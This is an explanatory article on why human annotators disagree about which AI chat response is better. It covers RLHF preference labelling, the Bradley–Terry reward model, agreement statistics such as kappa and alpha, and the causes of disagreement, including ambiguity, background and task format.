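# Why human annotators disagree about AI responses: background, bias, expertise and ambiguous wording

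## How a preference label is made and what it is used for

Developers first train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The resulting model writes fluently and holds a great deal of information, but it does not reliably answer what people ask. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, its responses can be unhelpful, misleading or unsafe, so developers add a later training stage that relies on judgements about which responses people prefer.

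Many of those judgements come from annotators, people whom a developer pays or asks to judge model responses. An annotator typically reads a prompt with two candidate responses, which researchers together call a comparison, and records which response is better. That record is a preference label. Annotators who judge the same comparison often choose differently. Some of these differences are mistakes, while others come from a vague request or from what the annotators know, like and believe. The cause matters because closer checking can remove a mistake but cannot settle a real difference of opinion.

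### From a prompt to a label

An underspecified prompt leaves open something an annotator needs in order to say which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a user's prompt, "Pretend you are a postgresql server." PostgreSQL is a widely used database program, which people often operate by typing commands into a text window. In one response, the model introduces itself as a PostgreSQL server "designed to be robust, scalable and perform well". In the other, it agrees to pretend, prints `postgres=#`, which PostgreSQL's command-line tool shows while it waits for a command, and adds "Now what?" The user may have wanted a character who talks about databases, or an imitation terminal to type into.

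The comparison comes from HelpSteer2, an open dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe in *HelpSteer2*. They took over 95% of their prompts from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users post their conversations, and kept only the users' side. They removed prompts that were in languages other than English or contained snippets of code, because they did not expect their annotators to be able to judge either. They then sorted the rest into about 1,000 topics and drew evenly from each, giving extra weight to the most complex requests. Leaving out code and other languages limits what the annotators can disagree about.

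Each prompt received two responses from different sources, because two responses from the same model can be so alike that a choice between them provides little information. NVIDIA's own models, of several sizes and generations, generated about 86% of the responses, another company's model generated 8%, and people wrote the remaining 6%.

About 1,000 annotators in the United States, whom NVIDIA hired through the labelling company Scale AI, then judged the responses. At least three people scored each one, and two more joined when the first three were far apart on helpfulness. Their guidelines began with reasons to skip a task, such as personal information or a need for real programming skill. None of these excludes the PostgreSQL request, which names a technical product but requires no code. Annotators then scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and on four narrower qualities, among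 them correctness and verbosity. The top mark for helpfulness was for a response "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". That standard is clear enough for a request to explain photosynthesis, but sensible people can disagree about the spirit of "pretend you are a server". The guidelines also let annotators assume that the conversation may continue, which arguably helps the terminal answer, because "Now what?" is a reasonable first reply but would be a poor final one.

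Zhang and colleagues derived each annotator's preference by subtracting one helpfulness score from the other. They counted a gap of one point as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one. An annotator who gave the terminal answer a 4 and the self-description a 2 would have a significant preference for the terminal answer.

NVIDIA's annotators also compared pairs of responses directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released these preferences for the same prompts and responses. The scale runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Annotators could reject both responses as invalid but could not call a tie, because the researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers and make people look harder at small differences. Annotators were to consider first how well each response followed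 the prompt's instructions, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter answer if everything else was equal. Each annotator also wrote a few sentences justifying the choice.

The two methods do not always give the same result. When two responses had equal helpfulness scores, annotators who had to choose between them still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Whether a dataset records a preference or indifference therefore depends partly on how the researchers asked the question.

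Several annotators have judged the comparison, but most training methods need a single label. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the researchers kept the three labels closest to one another, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. They dropped the comparison if those three labels were more than two points apart or if the average rounded to zero. Suppose three annotators gave the PostgreSQL pair −2, 1 and 2. These labels span four points, so the comparison would be dropped. Labels of −1, −1 and 1 span only two points, but they average −0.33, which rounds to zero, so the comparison would also be dropped. The first rule removed 10% of the comparisons, 22% had an overall preference of zero, and 7,118 remained.

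Wang and colleagues defend this filtering by arguing that nobody can confidently estimate the true preference in such cases. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a successor dataset, keeps the limit on spread and gives two possible reasons for a wide spread: the task was too subjective, or annotators missed something important. The rule discards the comparison in either case. The finished data therefore shows much more agreement than there was among the annotators. Zhang and colleagues could study the disagreements because the datasets' creators helped them release the individual labels, including those on comparisons that the filter had removed. They looked for diverging preferences, which are comparisons, such as the PostgreSQL pair, on which annotators favour opposite responses and at least one of them does so strongly.

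### From labels to a trained model

The usual way to train on preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version in three steps. First, developers fine-tune the chat model on good example responses. Second, they train a reward model on preference labels. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, which predicts how much people would like that response. Third, the chat model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty holds the chat model close to its starting point, to keep it from drifting into strange text that happens to score well.

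Training can require far more judgements than any group of annotators could supply, so developers collect a limited number of labels and train a reward model on them to score new responses. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chat model directly on the labels, without a reward model. With either method, developers can work from a fixed set of labels or, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, collect new ones as the chat model changes.

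An annotator supplies a choice, whereas the reward model has to produce a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, connects the two. If response A has reward rA and response B has reward rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose a reward model gives the terminal answer 1.5 and the self-description 0.5. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 1 / 1.37, or 0.73, so the model predicts that the terminal answer will be preferred 73% of the time. Equal rewards would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%. Because the prediction depends only on the difference, rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%. A single reward from such a model therefore has no meaning by itself, and rewards can't be used to rank responses to different prompts.

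Training uses the formula in reverse, to work out scores from labels. The reward model's initial scores are poor guesses, and each label adjusts them. The lower the label's predicted probability, the larger the adjustment. At a predicted 73%, a label for the terminal answer widens the gap by an amount proportional to 0.27, and a label for the self-description narrows it by an amount proportional to 0.73. With 73 labels for the terminal answer and 27 for the self-description, the adjustments cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73), and the gap stays at 1. Real comparisons get only a few labels each, or just one, so a reward model has to learn such proportions from patterns across thousands of comparisons.

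Training can also take into account how strong a preference is. Using HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues multiplied each correction to the reward model by the strength of the preference, so "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better". This weighting raised the score of reward models trained from scratch from 91.5 to 92.7 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

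### Where developers still use human labels

Human labels are no longer the only source of feedback at this stage of training. When a task has a right answer, as in mathematics or code that must pass tests, a program can check the response and assign the reward. For other tasks, a language model can replace the annotator in choosing between the two responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) attributes the spread of such AI feedback to the cost of human annotation, and warns that an AI judge modelled on human choices can inherit the biases of the people who made them. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes adding AI feedback as one of the main directions in which RLHF has developed.

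People still play a substantial part. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most model providers still depend heavily on RLHF with pairwise human comparisons, and one major provider also uses Constitutional AI, in which a model gives feedback based on written principles. The paper also says that there is little transparency about these practices. For example, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could equally mean human or machine judgements. The system card for the same model has a section on crowd workers, so people evidently did some of the work, but it is hard to tell from outside how much of it involved choosing between responses.

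Researchers also still collect new labels for tasks where no program can check the answer. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants gave 821 usable judgements about how a chat model should use its memory of a user. Unlike NVIDIA's annotators, these participants could answer "about the same".

Ordinary users do some of this work unpaid. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce a ChatGPT screen on which the user picks the better of two responses, and they presume that these choices are used to train a future reward model. These users know what their request was for, while a hired annotator has to guess the purpose of a prompt like "Pretend you are a postgresql server".

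### One shared scale, and four reasons to doubt it

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each response one reward, whoever is judging. This assumes that there is a single scale of quality, which every annotator reads with some random error. On this view, the 27 people who chose the self-description misread a real gap in quality, and on another day it might have been a different 27. But the same split would appear if 73 people always wanted a terminal and 27 always wanted a character, and the formula would return the same reward gap of 1. Chakraborty and colleagues regard the single scale as the main shortcoming of current methods, and in an appendix they list four sources of differing preferences that it leaves out.

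- Socio-demographic background, including race, ethnicity, age and gender. Their example is that women face more harassment online, and that gender affects how sensitive people are to online content.
- Personal bias and subjective context, which affect how people interpret language on controversial or divisive subjects.
- Uneven expertise, training and quality control. The authors call the result "imperfect preferences" and mention groups that wrongly consider some content offensive.
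- Linguistic ambiguity and missing context, where a word or phrase has several possible meanings and nothing nearby shows which one the writer meant.

The list summarizes earlier literature. Its sources on the role of social and cultural background in general are Denton and colleagues' *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021), on the identities of the people behind dataset labels, and two 2023 papers by Aroyo and colleagues, one of which presents a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. Sandri and colleagues' *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (2023), a study of disagreement in subjective tasks, is cited for three of the four entries. Sap and colleagues' *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022) is cited only under ambiguity, which is odd because it studies how annotators' beliefs and identities affect their labels for toxic language. Much of this work is about judging whether a text is offensive or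 unsafe. Choosing the better of two helpful answers is a different task, and the same causes may matter more or less there.

Chakraborty and colleagues did not measure how much disagreement each source produces. Their experiments test a training method that protects the worst-served group, and they use artificial annotators. In one experiment, a sentiment classifier stands in for a majority that likes positive film reviews, and a rule that favours shorter text stands in for a minority that likes brevity. In another, GPT-4 simulates the annotators. These experiments can show what happens to a minority with given preferences, but not why real people's preferences differ.

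The four entries also overlap. Filing a group's reaction under imperfect preferences assumes that the content was not offensive, and someone who thinks the group has good reason to object would file the same labels under background. Ambiguity is the obvious explanation for the disagreement over the PostgreSQL pair, and the one Zhang and colleagues chose, but expertise could matter too. An annotator who has used PostgreSQL will recognise `postgres=#` as a faithful imitation, while one who has not may take it for a stray bit of code. A third may understand both answers and simply find "Now what?" funny. Their written justifications might reveal these reasons, but a Bradley–Terry reward model is trained only on the numbers between −3 and 3.

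## How agreement is measured and how disagreement is traced to a cause

One disputed comparison, such as the PostgreSQL pair, is not enough to show why annotators disagree. Researchers measure how often annotators agree across a whole dataset, then look for patterns in who disagrees and on which comparisons, and check whether the same people disagree again later.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

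Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two annotators give the same label. Suppose two annotators judge 100 comparisons. Both choose response A on 45 and both choose response B on 25. They differ on the remaining 30, and each chooses A on 15 of those. Their raw agreement is 70 out of 100, or 0.70.

They would sometimes have agreed without reading anything. Each annotator chose A 60 times and B 40 times. Two people choosing at random in those proportions would both pick A 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both pick B 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), which makes 52% in all. Cohen's kappa expresses how far the annotators got beyond this chance level, as a share of the distance to perfect agreement:

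kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Kappa can be zero despite near-perfect agreement when almost all the labels are the same. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how chat models use remembered preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test cases and agreed on 99.5% of them, yet kappa was 0.000. This happens when one annotator gives every pair the same label and the other departs from it once. Chance agreement is then also 99.5%, and the data contain no evidence that the two people would agree on an exception. Preference labels are usually less lopsided. In Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, the second response won 41.6% of the tasks and the first won 36.5%.

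Plain kappa counts every mismatch equally, which discards information when annotators also record how strong a preference is. Wang and colleagues therefore use a quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. On their scale, labels of −3 and 3 are six points apart and get a penalty of 36, while −1 and 1 are two points apart and get a penalty of 4. Labels of 1 and 3 also get a penalty of 4, although both annotators prefer the same response, so a weighted kappa mixes agreement about which response is better with agreement about how much better it is.

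Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled at random. In the example of 100 comparisons it is 0.378, almost the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends Cohen's kappa for two annotators, the related Fleiss' kappa when several annotators have all seen every item, and alpha when some have not seen every item.

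In most large preference datasets, hundreds of annotators each see a small part of the data. Wang and colleagues chose Cohen's kappa for HelpSteer2 because few of their 1,000 annotators had judged the same set of items, but by Kraus and Kroll's rule, that is a reason to use alpha. The choice may not matter much in practice. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.43 and an alpha of 0.44 on the same set of preference labels.

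### Published agreement, 2020 to 2026

The early RLHF papers reported raw agreement. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators chose the better of two summaries and agreed with one another 72% of the time. The researchers agreed 73% of the time on the same task, so closer involvement in the project did not bring more agreement. Their agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have shown one researcher something they had missed, or one may have given way to the other.

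OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the contractors who produced the training labels, and 77.3% among a separate group who had not taken the screening test. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers, and calls this poor.

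Later figures come from more varied tasks. The crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* (2023) judged helpfulness and safety together. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, four annotators, all with degrees, judged each pair. Zhang and colleagues computed agreement on the unfiltered labels of HelpSteer2 and of MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons that Miranda and colleagues released in 2024. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators were students. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts with at least a master's degree compared long research reports written by models.

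| Year | Source | Labels compared | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Annotators with each other | Raw, ties excluded | 72% |
| 2022 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Annotators with each other, in two groups | Raw | 72.6% and 77.3% |
| 2022 | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with crowdworkers | Raw | About 63% |
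| 2023 | *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, one overall preference | Raw | 61.65% |
| 2024 | *HREF* | Each annotator with the other three | Raw | 67.0% |
| 2024 | Wang and colleagues | HelpSteer2-Preference, before and after filtering | Weighted kappa | 0.489 and 0.878 |
| 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | HelpSteer2, differences between scores, unfiltered | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | MultiPref, unfiltered | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
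| 2025 | Dsouza and Kovatchev | Students, unfiltered | Weighted kappa | 0.43 |
| 2025 | *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Annotators, after filtering | Weighted kappa | 0.890 |
| 2026 | Lv and colleagues | Experts with each other | Fleiss' kappa (and raw) | 0.428 (71.4%) |

An agreement percentage can be converted to a kappa if annotators had to pick a winner and picked each response half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, so 72% corresponds to a kappa of 0.44, 77.3% to 0.55 and 63% to 0.26. By this rough conversion, the early figures fall in about the same range as the later unfiltered ones. The table gives no evidence that annotators agree more today than in 2020, although the tasks have also become harder.

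Kappa is a poor basis for ranking the datasets, because the largest differences come from filtering. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the raw labels had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest labels on each comparison and dropping comparisons whose labels were widely spread raised it to 0.843, and dropping comparisons that averaged out to a tie raised it to 0.878. These steps select for agreement, so they would raise kappa even if annotators had answered at random. *HelpSteer3-Preference* attributes its kappa of 0.890 partly to strict recruitment and quality control, but that figure was also computed after this kind of filtering, so it is weak evidence of how much the specialists agreed at first.

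Measured agreement also depends on the question and the answer scale. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students gave the same answer on 59% of comparisons, but the figure rises to 81% if "neither" counts as agreeing with any answer. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators judged how attractive images were. They were unanimous on 42.4% of pairs when they compared two images, but on only 5.7% of images when they scored each on a five-point scale. Most of that gap arises because five people more easily pick the same answer from three options than from five. With the scores converted into preferences on the same 612 pairs, alpha was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.309 for preferences derived from scores.

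Researchers also decide how hard the comparisons are. Lv and colleagues discarded weak reports and kept the two best for each query, because their system would have learned little from pairs with an obvious winner. That choice lowers agreement even among careful experts.

High agreement also does not show that labels are right. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA project that defined television violence so precisely that annotators agreed closely. The resulting labels put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

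### One agreement figure, several possible causes

The same agreement rate can have very different causes, even when everyone computes it in the same way. The 72% from the summarisation work would arise if one summary were always better and every annotator carelessly picked the worse one 17% of the time (0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.72). It would also arise if nobody were careless but 17% of annotators had exactly the opposite taste to the rest, or if 44% of the comparisons were obvious to everyone and annotators chose at random on the other 56% (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.72).

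Collecting several labels for the same comparison helps to narrow down the cause of disagreement. When OpenAI's researchers used the most common of three labels instead of a single label, agreement with the researchers' own choices rose from 72% to 77%. If all the disagreement had come from comparisons so evenly balanced that people chose at random, the most common label would have been random too, and agreement would have stayed at 72%. If it had all come from carelessness, or all from opposite tastes, agreement would have risen to about 78%, assuming that the researchers erred or differed at the same rate as the annotators. The margin of error is a few points, but the result suggests that evenly balanced comparisons caused little of the disagreement in those data.

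However, voting can't show whether annotators disagreed because of carelessness or opposite tastes. Telling these apart means checking whether the same people are in the minority each time, which requires knowing who gave each label.

### Splitting a label into parts

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works, sorts the causes of disagreement into data, annotator and task factors. Data factors are properties of the item, such as missing context, ambiguous language or a question with no single answer. Annotator factors include a person's traits, group identities and lapses. Task factors are decisions by whoever runs the project, such as the guideline wording, screen layout, rating scale, item order and working conditions. The four-part list from Chakraborty and colleagues omits most of these task factors, although project managers can change them more easily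 than the other factors.

The factors also combine. An ambiguous phrase may divide people along lines of age or culture, for instance, which makes it both a data factor and an annotator factor. Writing a label as a sum makes room for such combinations:

label = baseline + item + annotator + group + group-by-item + task format + occasion + remainder

Here the label is how strongly the annotator prefers one response over the other. If the annotator only chooses between A and B, the same sum can represent the log-odds of choosing A. The Bradley–Terry model keeps only the item term, which is the difference between the two rewards, and treats everything else as random error.

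| Part | An example from the PostgreSQL pair | Data that can isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | People of all kinds lean towards the terminal answer | Several annotators on the same comparison |
| Annotator | One person favours whichever response comes second, here and elsewhere | Annotator identifiers, and many labels per person on shared comparisons |
| Group | Programmers share that habit | Recorded backgrounds, with several people in each group |
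| Group-by-item | Programmers favour the terminal answer on this pair, and other people do not | Several members of each group on the same comparison |
| Task format | People score the answers equally but pick the terminal when they must choose | The same comparison in two formats |
| Occasion | The same person chooses differently a week later | The same person judging the same comparison twice in the same format |

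The remainder includes a person's own reaction to a particular pair, such as finding "Now what?" funny. Researchers can separate that reaction from a passing lapse only if the same person judges the pair more than once. A preference for short answers is also easy to attribute to the wrong cause. If short answers appear equally often in first and second place, the preference will not show up as a general preference for either position, so researchers can detect it only if they record which response was shorter.

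Two recent studies estimated some of these parts, and both found that the annotator mattered a great deal. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares stories by models that reason before writing with stories by models that do not. The researchers used a statistical model with one term for the pair of stories and one for the annotator, and fitted it to 18 combinations of language models and qualities. Annotators varied more than pairs in 12 of the 18. When the researchers allowed only for chance in the selection of pairs, GPT-5 came out ahead of GPT-4o on overall preference in at least 99.9% of resamples, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after they also allowed for the selection of annotators.

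In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that language models had produced for a set of sentences. Differences between annotators accounted for 29.1% of the variation in ratings, reactions of particular annotators to particular items for 22.9%, and the items themselves for 7.3%, while 32.6% was unexplained. Leaving out one annotator could change which model ranked first, and Claude 3 Haiku ranged from first place to last depending on who was left out. Three people are too few to reliably estimate how much annotators vary in general. Taste also matters more for stories and emojis than for most requests to a chat model, so similar figures for factual answers would be surprising.

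### What public datasets leave out

Most public preference datasets can't support even this much analysis. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that open datasets with diverse annotators often give each person a different set of responses. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) ran into obstacles with two datasets. PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chat models, has one participant per conversation, so no two people judge the same item. HelpSteer2 originally came with combined scores and no record of who gave them. In OpenAI's summarisation data, most comparisons have a single label, although each annotator also received some comparisons from a shared pool.

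MultiPref is an unusually informative dataset. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it includes identifiers for its 227 annotators, and two crowdworkers and two experts (people with a relevant graduate degree) judged each comparison. MultiPref's creators assumed that annotators within each group would not vary, but Jha found that the two experts on a comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time, so an annotator's group does not reliably indicate how they will judge. Because nobody judged the same comparison twice, the data cannot show whether an annotator's preference is lasting or passing.

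MultiPref is also very sparse. It has under 2% of the nearly 2.4 million labels it would have if all 227 people had judged all 10,461 comparisons. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) describes a dense design, in which 100 annotators each judged the same 400 pairs of answers. That produced 40,000 preference judgements, about as many labels as MultiPref spread over 26 times as many comparisons. The dense design shows clearly who differs from whom, but on a narrow range of requests. Most developers would rather have a wider range of requests for training a reward model.

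Statistical models can fill some gaps, but only by assuming something about the cause of disagreement. Xu and Jurgens describe a long-established family of models that assume each item has one true label and attribute all disagreement to unreliable annotators. *RE-PO* (2025) uses MultiPref's identifiers to estimate each person's reliability and gives unreliable people less weight in training. It rates most annotators as reliable and a sizeable minority as less so. A careful annotator with unusual tastes would probably get a low rating, just as a careless one would.

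### The same people, asked in two ways

Dsouza and Kovatchev collected a rarer kind of data, in which the same people judged the same responses in two formats. They took 720 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset, half from the "helpful" part and half from the "harmless" part. Their annotators were 33 computer science graduate students, who first had an hour of training. In one format, a student scored a single response from 1 to 5. In the other, the student saw both responses, chose one or neither, and said whether the difference was small or large. The same two students judged each comparison in both formats, at different times and in a different order. The researchers asked about "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined.

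Students agreed with each other to a similar degree in the two formats. The weighted kappa was .48 for single scores and .43 for direct comparisons. Those figures are on different scales, so the researchers also converted the scores into preferences. Students' preferences then matched 54% of the time with single scores and 59% with comparisons, and the kappas were .38 and .40. These results count against the common belief that people compare more reliably than they score, though the study of images found a modest advantage for comparison.

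The researchers then compared each student's scores with that student's own direct choices. The two implied the same preference only 60% of the time, with a kappa of .50. The paper describes this agreement across formats as weaker than agreement between students using the same format, but that is true only after the researchers removed the strongest disagreements. In the full data, students agreed with themselves across formats somewhat more than they agreed with another student in the same format, as one would expect if they had some stable views of their own.

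Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two labels were at least three points apart, which applied to 9.8% of the single scores and 13% of the comparisons. How much the students disagreed on an item in one format barely predicted how much they disagreed on it in the other (a correlation of about 0.2), and the two sets of ambiguous items had an overlap of 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical. The researchers also used language models as annotators, and the items the models disagreed on overlapped even less with those the students disagreed on, at under 0.07. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are "universally ambiguous" and that disagreement depends mostly on the format and the choice of annotators.

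Two annotators are too few to establish that a comparison is clear. If a comparison splits the population evenly, with strong feelings on both sides, two people drawn at random will agree on it half the time, and it will look clear. With five people, the chance of missing the split falls to about 6%. The number of annotators also affects how common disagreement appears to be. Zhang and colleagues define diverging preferences the same way that Dsouza and Kovatchev define ambiguous comparisons. They found them in 39% of MultiPref, where four people judge each comparison, while Dsouza and Kovatchev's figure was 13%. Some of that gap must come from having four chances to find a dissenter.

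The overlap of 0.25 is also weaker evidence against ambiguity in the items themselves than it looks. Two unrelated sets of these sizes would overlap by about 0.11. If 20% of comparisons were divisive in both formats, and students chose a side on them at random each time, each round would flag half of the divisive comparisons, or 10% of the total, which is close to the observed rate. Only half of those would be flagged again in the other round, so the overlap would be 0.5 even though the ambiguity belonged entirely to the items. The observed figure is more than a third of the way from 0.11 to 0.5.

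If the students had held firm views, the same two people would have disagreed on the same items both times. The low overlap therefore shows that their disagreements were unstable, but not that the format was responsible, because nobody repeated the task in the same format. A student who changed their answer may have responded to the new question, reinterpreted "quality" or simply thought differently that day. People often change their answers to an identical question, so answering on a different occasion could by itself have had a large effect. The annotators were also all students on one course, so differences between groups could have had little effect.

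The study shows that when two annotators judge each item in only one format, the items they disagree on are a poor guide to which items are inherently ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues instead looked for the causes of disagreement by reading the disputed items, and most often found differences of taste or vague requests.

### Inferring the cause from someone's labels

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to identify the causes of disagreement using only annotators' labels of whether a chat model's response is safe. They distinguish operational failures, in which annotators misunderstand or misapply the task, from ambiguous rules and differences in values. Better training can fix a misunderstanding and clearer wording can fix an ambiguous rule, but a difference in values requires a decision about whose view should count.

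The researchers build a small, readable model of each annotator. First, a language model helps them list features that a conversation may have, such as a mention of weapons or a refusal by the chat model. Software then marks which features each conversation contains. Finally, the researchers fit simple rules that predict when a given annotator will call a response unsafe, for example when two particular features occur together. Because every annotator's rules use the same features, the researchers can list the rules that one person follows and another does not.

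As a test, they had the same language model label conversations twice, once instructed to treat weapons as safe and once to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules correctly reflected the difference. The rules predicted between 71% and 83% of new labels from five language models on two standard datasets. They then compared each person's rules with rules fitted to experts' labels in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the same 350 conversations. Some people marked a response as unsafe because the user's message was harmful, although the task was to judge only the response. Others objected when the chat model changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic.

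Oesterling and colleagues call the first pattern an operational failure and the other two policy ambiguity. The researchers infer these causes from the patterns their method finds, but an annotator who understood the task and thought a pleasant reply to a hateful message was unsafe would produce much the same labels as one who had misread the instructions. The researchers acknowledge that ambiguity is often hard to separate from differences in values, since clarifying a rule can mean choosing between values. Their accuracy tests also used language models as annotators, which may behave more regularly than people.

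Applying the method to preference labels would take further work. It assumes that a response is safe unless something counts against it, whereas either response in a comparison can have merits and faults. It also needs many labels per person. MultiPref has about 184 per annotator on average, roughly half as many as DICES, and different people labeled different items. Even so, researchers could use rules of this kind to choose which explanation to test.

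The most direct test is to change the suspected cause and collect the labels again. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, and the kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. But over the same period they also kept only the three closest labels and removed annotators who often disagreed with others, so it is unclear how much the clearer guidelines helped. *Safe RLHF* reports a cleaner comparison, in which only the question changed and the rest of the labelling procedure stayed the same. Crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Some of the original disagreement probably came from people weighing the two qualities differently, but annotators still disagreed about a third of the time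 on each question.

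## Ambiguous requests and missing context

The crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* agreed more often once the researchers split one vague question into two narrower ones. Annotators guess when the question they are given is vague. They also guess when the user's words have two meanings, or are clear but leave out who is asking and why, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

### Words, situation and criterion

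"What is a transformer?" can be a question about electrical equipment or about the neural networks inside chat models. An annotator who assumes the first will mark down a good answer to the second. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, use this question as their example of an ambiguous query. They had the language model GPT-4o sort 3,580 queries from five datasets for testing chat models into overlapping types. Only 1.87% were ambiguous, while 18.27% were incomplete, such as "What is the best team in the league?", which does not name the league. Most (76.17%) were open-ended, meaning many different detailed answers would do.

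Annotators working on these datasets therefore rarely face double meanings but often lack information about the user. Three language models all classified 1,881 of the queries, just over half, as needing more context. The question "Is coffee good for you?" is clear, but a reply about alertness and antioxidants that suits a healthy reader could mislead someone with high blood pressure.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, apply a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen to such cases. A value judgement is "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. Pitis and colleagues argue that many comparisons, perhaps most, require a non-basic judgement. The better reply may depend on whether the user is a doctor, for a medical question, or on the user's country, for an etiquette question.

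In their model, an annotator first infers from the prompt what the user wants and then compares how well the responses serve that purpose. Suppose 70% of annotators read "Pretend you are a postgresql server" as a request for a terminal, and 30% read it as a request for a character. The terminal answer's reward is 2 points higher for the first purpose, and the self-description's reward is 2 points higher for the second. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2-point gap means 88% of annotators choose the better answer for the purpose they inferred. The terminal answer then gets 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12, or about 65% of the votes, and two annotators agree 55% of the time. If the user had written "act as a terminal", everyone would infer the same purpose, and two annotators would agree 79% of the time.

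Annotators who understand both the words and the user can still disagree about what they are supposed to judge. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful" in *Position*, a paper on whether preference labels record real preferences. One annotator may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Suppose a user writes, "I failed my driving test again," and one response explains the most common reasons for failing, another sympathises, and a third sets out a practice schedule. Each annotator could correctly prefer a different response under their own reading of "helpful", but the dataset would record all three choices as judgements of helpfulness.

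In questionnaire design, a question has measurement invariance if it works the same way for everyone who answers it. "Which response is more helpful?" lacks this property when people read "helpful" differently. Repeating the question does not expose the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give consistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking annotators how they understood the criterion, or using differential item functioning analysis to look for questions that work differently in different groups.

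Clearer wording can fix disagreement caused by a misread criterion, but if annotators want different things, they may need a chat model that adapts to each user. Both causes of disagreement may be present at once, since a person who values comfort is probably also more likely to read "helpful" as "comforting".

The answer format can also make uncertainty look like conflict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish the options an annotator would accept from the one the annotator has to pick. They express the relation as a product of matrices:

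recorded choices = F × E × stable views

The stable views are the shares of annotators who, after careful thought, would accept each possible set of options. E contains the probabilities of attention slips, and F describes how people pick one option when they would accept several. Suppose ten annotators find both PostgreSQL answers reasonable, and six happen to pick the terminal. The labels split 60/40, just as they would if six people accepted only the terminal and four accepted only the self-description.

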